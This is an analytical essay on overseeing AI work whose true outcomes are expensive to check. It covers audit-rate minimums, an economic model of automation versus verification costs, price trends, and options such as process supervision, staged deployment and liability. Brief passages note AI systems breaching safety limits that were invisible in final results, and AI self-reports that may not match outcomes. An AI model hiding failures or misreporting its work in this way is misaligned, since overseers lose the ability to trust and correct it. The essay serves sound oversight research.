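Finally, the overseer should set a minimum audit rate and stop making claims about outcomes if audits fall below it. To estimate a success rate of about 93% to within three points, the utility needs 278 random checks, which is 2.8% of its 10,000 monthly repairs. If the audits must also deter false reports, and a contractor caught making one would lose 19 times what it stood to gain, the minimum is 5%. A new version of the AI system needs its own 278 checks before anyone quotes a success rate for it.

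When the audit rate falls below the minimum, the utility should report only its proxy measurements, under their own names. It should also suspend any bonus or expansion that depends on the success rate, because otherwise nobody will face consequences for the missing audits. Someone who does not run the system should set the minimum before the first disappointing result.

### Why deploying unverified work can pay

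There is an economic reason to expect proxies to replace outcomes more often as AI improves. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. They order tasks from easiest to hardest, numbered from 0 to 1, and write the cost of automating task *i* as

*c*_A(*i*) = *i*/*K*,

where *K* measures computing power and the knowledge available to AI systems. The cost of verifying it is

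*c*_H(*i*) = *w* × *t*(*i*)/*S*,

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t*(*i*) is the time until the true outcome becomes apparent, and *S* is the expert's experience. A firm automates a task when *c*_A is below the wage, and can afford to verify the result when *c*_H is below its verification budget, *B*. As *K* grows, more tasks become cheap to automate, but *K* does not appear in the cost of verification. A growing share of tasks can therefore end up in what Catalini and colleagues call the "runaway risk zone", where automation is cheap and verification is unaffordable.

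Verification could even become more expensive. In the economic model, people gain experience through routine work and training exercises, and lose some of it over time. If AI takes over half the routine work and nobody adds training to replace it, experience eventually halves, and the cost of verification at the same wage doubles.

Firms deploy the unverified work anyway because they keep the savings and bear only part of the damage. For example, the $1,500 inspection of a pipe repair under a busy road is worth $3,600 to the city as a whole. If the contractor would pay only 10% of the $100,000 loss from a missed failure, the inspection is worth $360 to the contractor, so the contractor will not buy it. A contractor who did would have higher costs than its competitors.

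Catalini and colleagues base their conclusion on the assumptions that human time and experience limit verification, and that computing power and AI's stock of knowledge keep growing. They set the wage and the verification budget outside the core model, although both could change as verifiers become scarce. They also assume that using AI to verify AI is a false economy, because similar systems make similar mistakes. The paper is theoretical and does not fit its equations to data. It leaves the full mathematics of several extensions for a later version.

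Its formula also leaves out much of what a physical check costs. In the formula, experience reduces the cost of verification. An experienced investor, for example, may be able to judge a business plan years before the result is known. But even an experienced engineer needs an instrument or an excavation to tell whether a particular buried joint is leaking. The argument applies to such checks only if their cost falls more slowly than the cost of AI work.

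### What has happened to the two costs

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. A company that always switches to the best model may therefore save nothing.

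The prices of physical checks have changed far more slowly. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Commodity* (2026) shows that American medical laboratory prices were about 8% lower in October 2026 than in March 2009. The bureau's *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026) shows that laboratories' prices rose about 7% between December 2003 and January 2026. Most other prices rose much more over those years, so laboratory tests became cheaper in real terms, but only by a few per cent a year.

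The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded an 84% rise in construction prices between November 2009 and April 2026. A table by the builders' association AGC (2026) shows construction prices up 45.1% between February 2020 and July 2026, compared with 29.1% for consumer prices. These figures are rough guides, because medical tests differ from protein assays and construction covers far more than digging, but none of them shows anything close to a fivefold fall each year.

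The main objection to Catalini and colleagues' argument is that automation also makes checking cheaper, and average prices could hide this. Automated laboratories can run experiments on a large scale. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to one that tested more than 36,000 recipes for making protein without living cells, in six rounds. The work cut the cost of producing protein by 40%, which could also make assays somewhat cheaper, since a laboratory has to make a protein before testing it.

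Automation can reduce the labour a check needs by more than it reduces the time the check takes. In the robot tests by Sandhu and colleagues, automation removed nearly all the human work but raised the number of trials per hour by only about 55%, because the robots still had to move the objects.

Automated laboratories are also specialised. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that existing ones can run only the procedures they were built for and take extensive manual engineering to adapt. Their system designs and configures the laboratory set-up it needs, which could remove much of this work. So far they have validated the complete process with one real experiment, the synthesis of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals). *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) adds that researchers measure the benefits of automated laboratories in different ways and have not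 yet fully established their value. A laboratory may need fewer experiments to find a good material without making each experiment cheaper.

Some of the savings come from replacing a measurement with a prediction. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that predicts expensive, high-resolution measurements from cheap, low-resolution ones, and takes the expensive measurement when it is too uncertain about its prediction. This is a sensible use of a budget, but the predicted readings are proxies, so the laboratory also has to take the expensive measurement for a random sample of the cases in which the agent is confident.

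When checking takes up most of the budget, making checks cheaper helps more than making ideas cheaper. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of discovery by AI, shows that the rate of discovery then depends mainly on how many candidates people can verify. If generating a protein design costs ten cents and testing it costs $200, then $100,000 pays to generate and test 499 designs. Generating designs for free would raise this to 500, while halving the price of the test would raise it to 999.

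On this evidence, the gap between the two costs is real. It is clearest for excavations and narrower for standard assays that a laboratory can automate. It matters less when the AI's work needs a lot of physical labour, because cutting the cost of plans to a tenth doesn't let crews repair pipes ten times as fast. Unchecked results can accumulate fastest where a cheap digital decision has immediate physical effects, as when an AI system changes the settings of thousands of valves or heating systems.

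### When no affordable check exists

An overseer who can't afford enough checks still has several options, and can combine them. Each leaves something unverified.

| Option | What the overseer still does not know |
|---|---|
| Supervise the process | Whether the approved steps produced the intended outcome |
| Allow only reversible actions | Whether an action worked, and whether undoing it removed all its effects |
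| Deploy in stages | How the system performs in conditions, or over periods, that the early stages did not cover |
| Assign liability or require insurance | The outcome of any job that nobody investigates |
| Invest in cheaper measurement | How often the new measurement disagrees with the outcome |
| Leave the task to people | Whether the people's work succeeded |

*Supervising the process.* In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued that developers should supervise the steps of an AI system's reasoning instead of its final results. They were thinking of tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, where good data on outcomes are scarce. Later laboratory work supports part of the idea. In the AISLE benchmark, run records showed breaches of safety limits that would not have been visible from the final sample, and LabApprentice's step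 checks took only minutes of a long experiment.

Process supervision works best when earlier physical checks have shown which steps matter. Hospitals, for example, can't test every surgical instrument for germs without contaminating it. Instead, they monitor the temperature, pressure and time of each sterilising cycle, and regularly run the machine with hardy bacterial spores to confirm that those settings still kill them. Nobody has comparable evidence for a new kind of repair, so a crew could follow every approved step and still leave a leak. The overseer also needs instrument logs, because a written account of the steps is only another report by the system.

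*Reversible actions.* An AI system can safely try more actions if somebody can undo them. A utility might let it adjust valves but not cut pipes. Laboratories have less room for this than offices do because a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes. Catalini and colleagues recommend that a system return to a cautious standard policy when people can't verify its work with confidence. For the valves, this could mean restoring the usual settings whenever a pressure sensor stops sending data.

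An action is reversible in practice only if somebody notices the problem before the damage becomes permanent. A closed valve is easy to reopen, but if it leaves a hospital without water and there is no sensor nearby, reopening it the next morning is too late. The limit must therefore depend on how quickly the overseer would find out, as well as on whether the equipment can be restored.

*Staged deployment.* The overseer can begin at a few sites, check most of the results there and expand only if they are good. Catalini and colleagues propose a limit on the amount of AI work, *L*:

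*L* ≤ *X*/((1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)).

Here *X* is the amount of bad unverified work the overseer will tolerate, *s* is the share of work that people verify, and *τ* measures how well the system follows human intentions. For pipe repairs, 1 − *τ* can stand for the failure rate. If 4% of repairs fail, inspectors check 10% of all repairs, and the utility will tolerate 50 undetected failures a month, the limit is 50/(0.04 × 0.9), or about 1,389 repairs a month. Checking half of the repairs would raise the limit to 2,500. If the failure rate were really 8%, the limit at the 10% audit rate would fall to 694, so the utility needs enough physical checks to estimate the failure rate before it can rely on the formula.

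Small early stages also provide little evidence about rare failures. If 100 repairs in the first stage are all sound, the failure rate could still be 3%, which would mean 300 failures among 10,000 repairs. And if joints tend to fail after two years, inspectors will miss those failures in a three-month stage, however many joints they check.

*Liability and insurance.* Making the deployer pay for damage gives it a reason to buy checks. In the busy-road example, the $1,500 inspection becomes worthwhile to the contractor once it expects to bear about 42% of the $100,000 loss. But somebody has to discover the failure and trace it to the contractor. If that happens only half the time, the contractor must pay 83% of the loss in each proven case to have the same incentive. If it happens 30% of the time, the contractor would have to pay about 139% of the loss, which is more than full compensation.

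An insurer can pay for losses that would bankrupt a small contractor, and can make physical audits a condition of cover. Catalini and colleagues expect firms that can insure the results of AI work to gain an advantage over firms that only sell the software, and they suggest making such insurance compulsory. But compensation does not undo an injury, and an insurer needs failure rates to set its premiums. For a new system with few measured outcomes, it has to guess the rate, charge a high premium or refuse cover.

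Buying instruments that make checks cheaper is worthwhile if the overseer expects to use them often enough. Suppose a network of leak sensors costs $400,000 and cuts the cost of a check from $1,500 to $100. The network pays for itself after 286 checks, not counting the cost of excavations to test whether the sensors are right. A single utility may still spend too little on measurement, because its competitors or neighbours can use what it learns without paying. Catalini and colleagues therefore argue that governments should treat verification tools and reliable outcome data as public goods.

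*Leaving the task to people* avoids adding a new source of failures, but it does not make the outcomes visible. Physical measurements exposed serious faults in the work of human pollution auditors in Gujarat and human road builders in Indonesia. An overseer who compares an AI system with people should apply the same checks to both, or the people will look better because nobody measured their failures.

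People may also have to compete with firms that automate the work. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini argues that limiting AI to assisting human workers is unlikely to last under competitive pressure. That is a reason to set the limit by contract or regulation where the potential harm is serious. The case for keeping people in charge is strongest when a failure would be irreversible, appear late and give no warning that could be detected cheaply. For instance, a gas company could let an AI system recommend which pipelines to inspect while its engineers decide which ones are safe to leave in service. Crews could then check the engineers' decisions by digging up a random sample of the pipelines judged safe.
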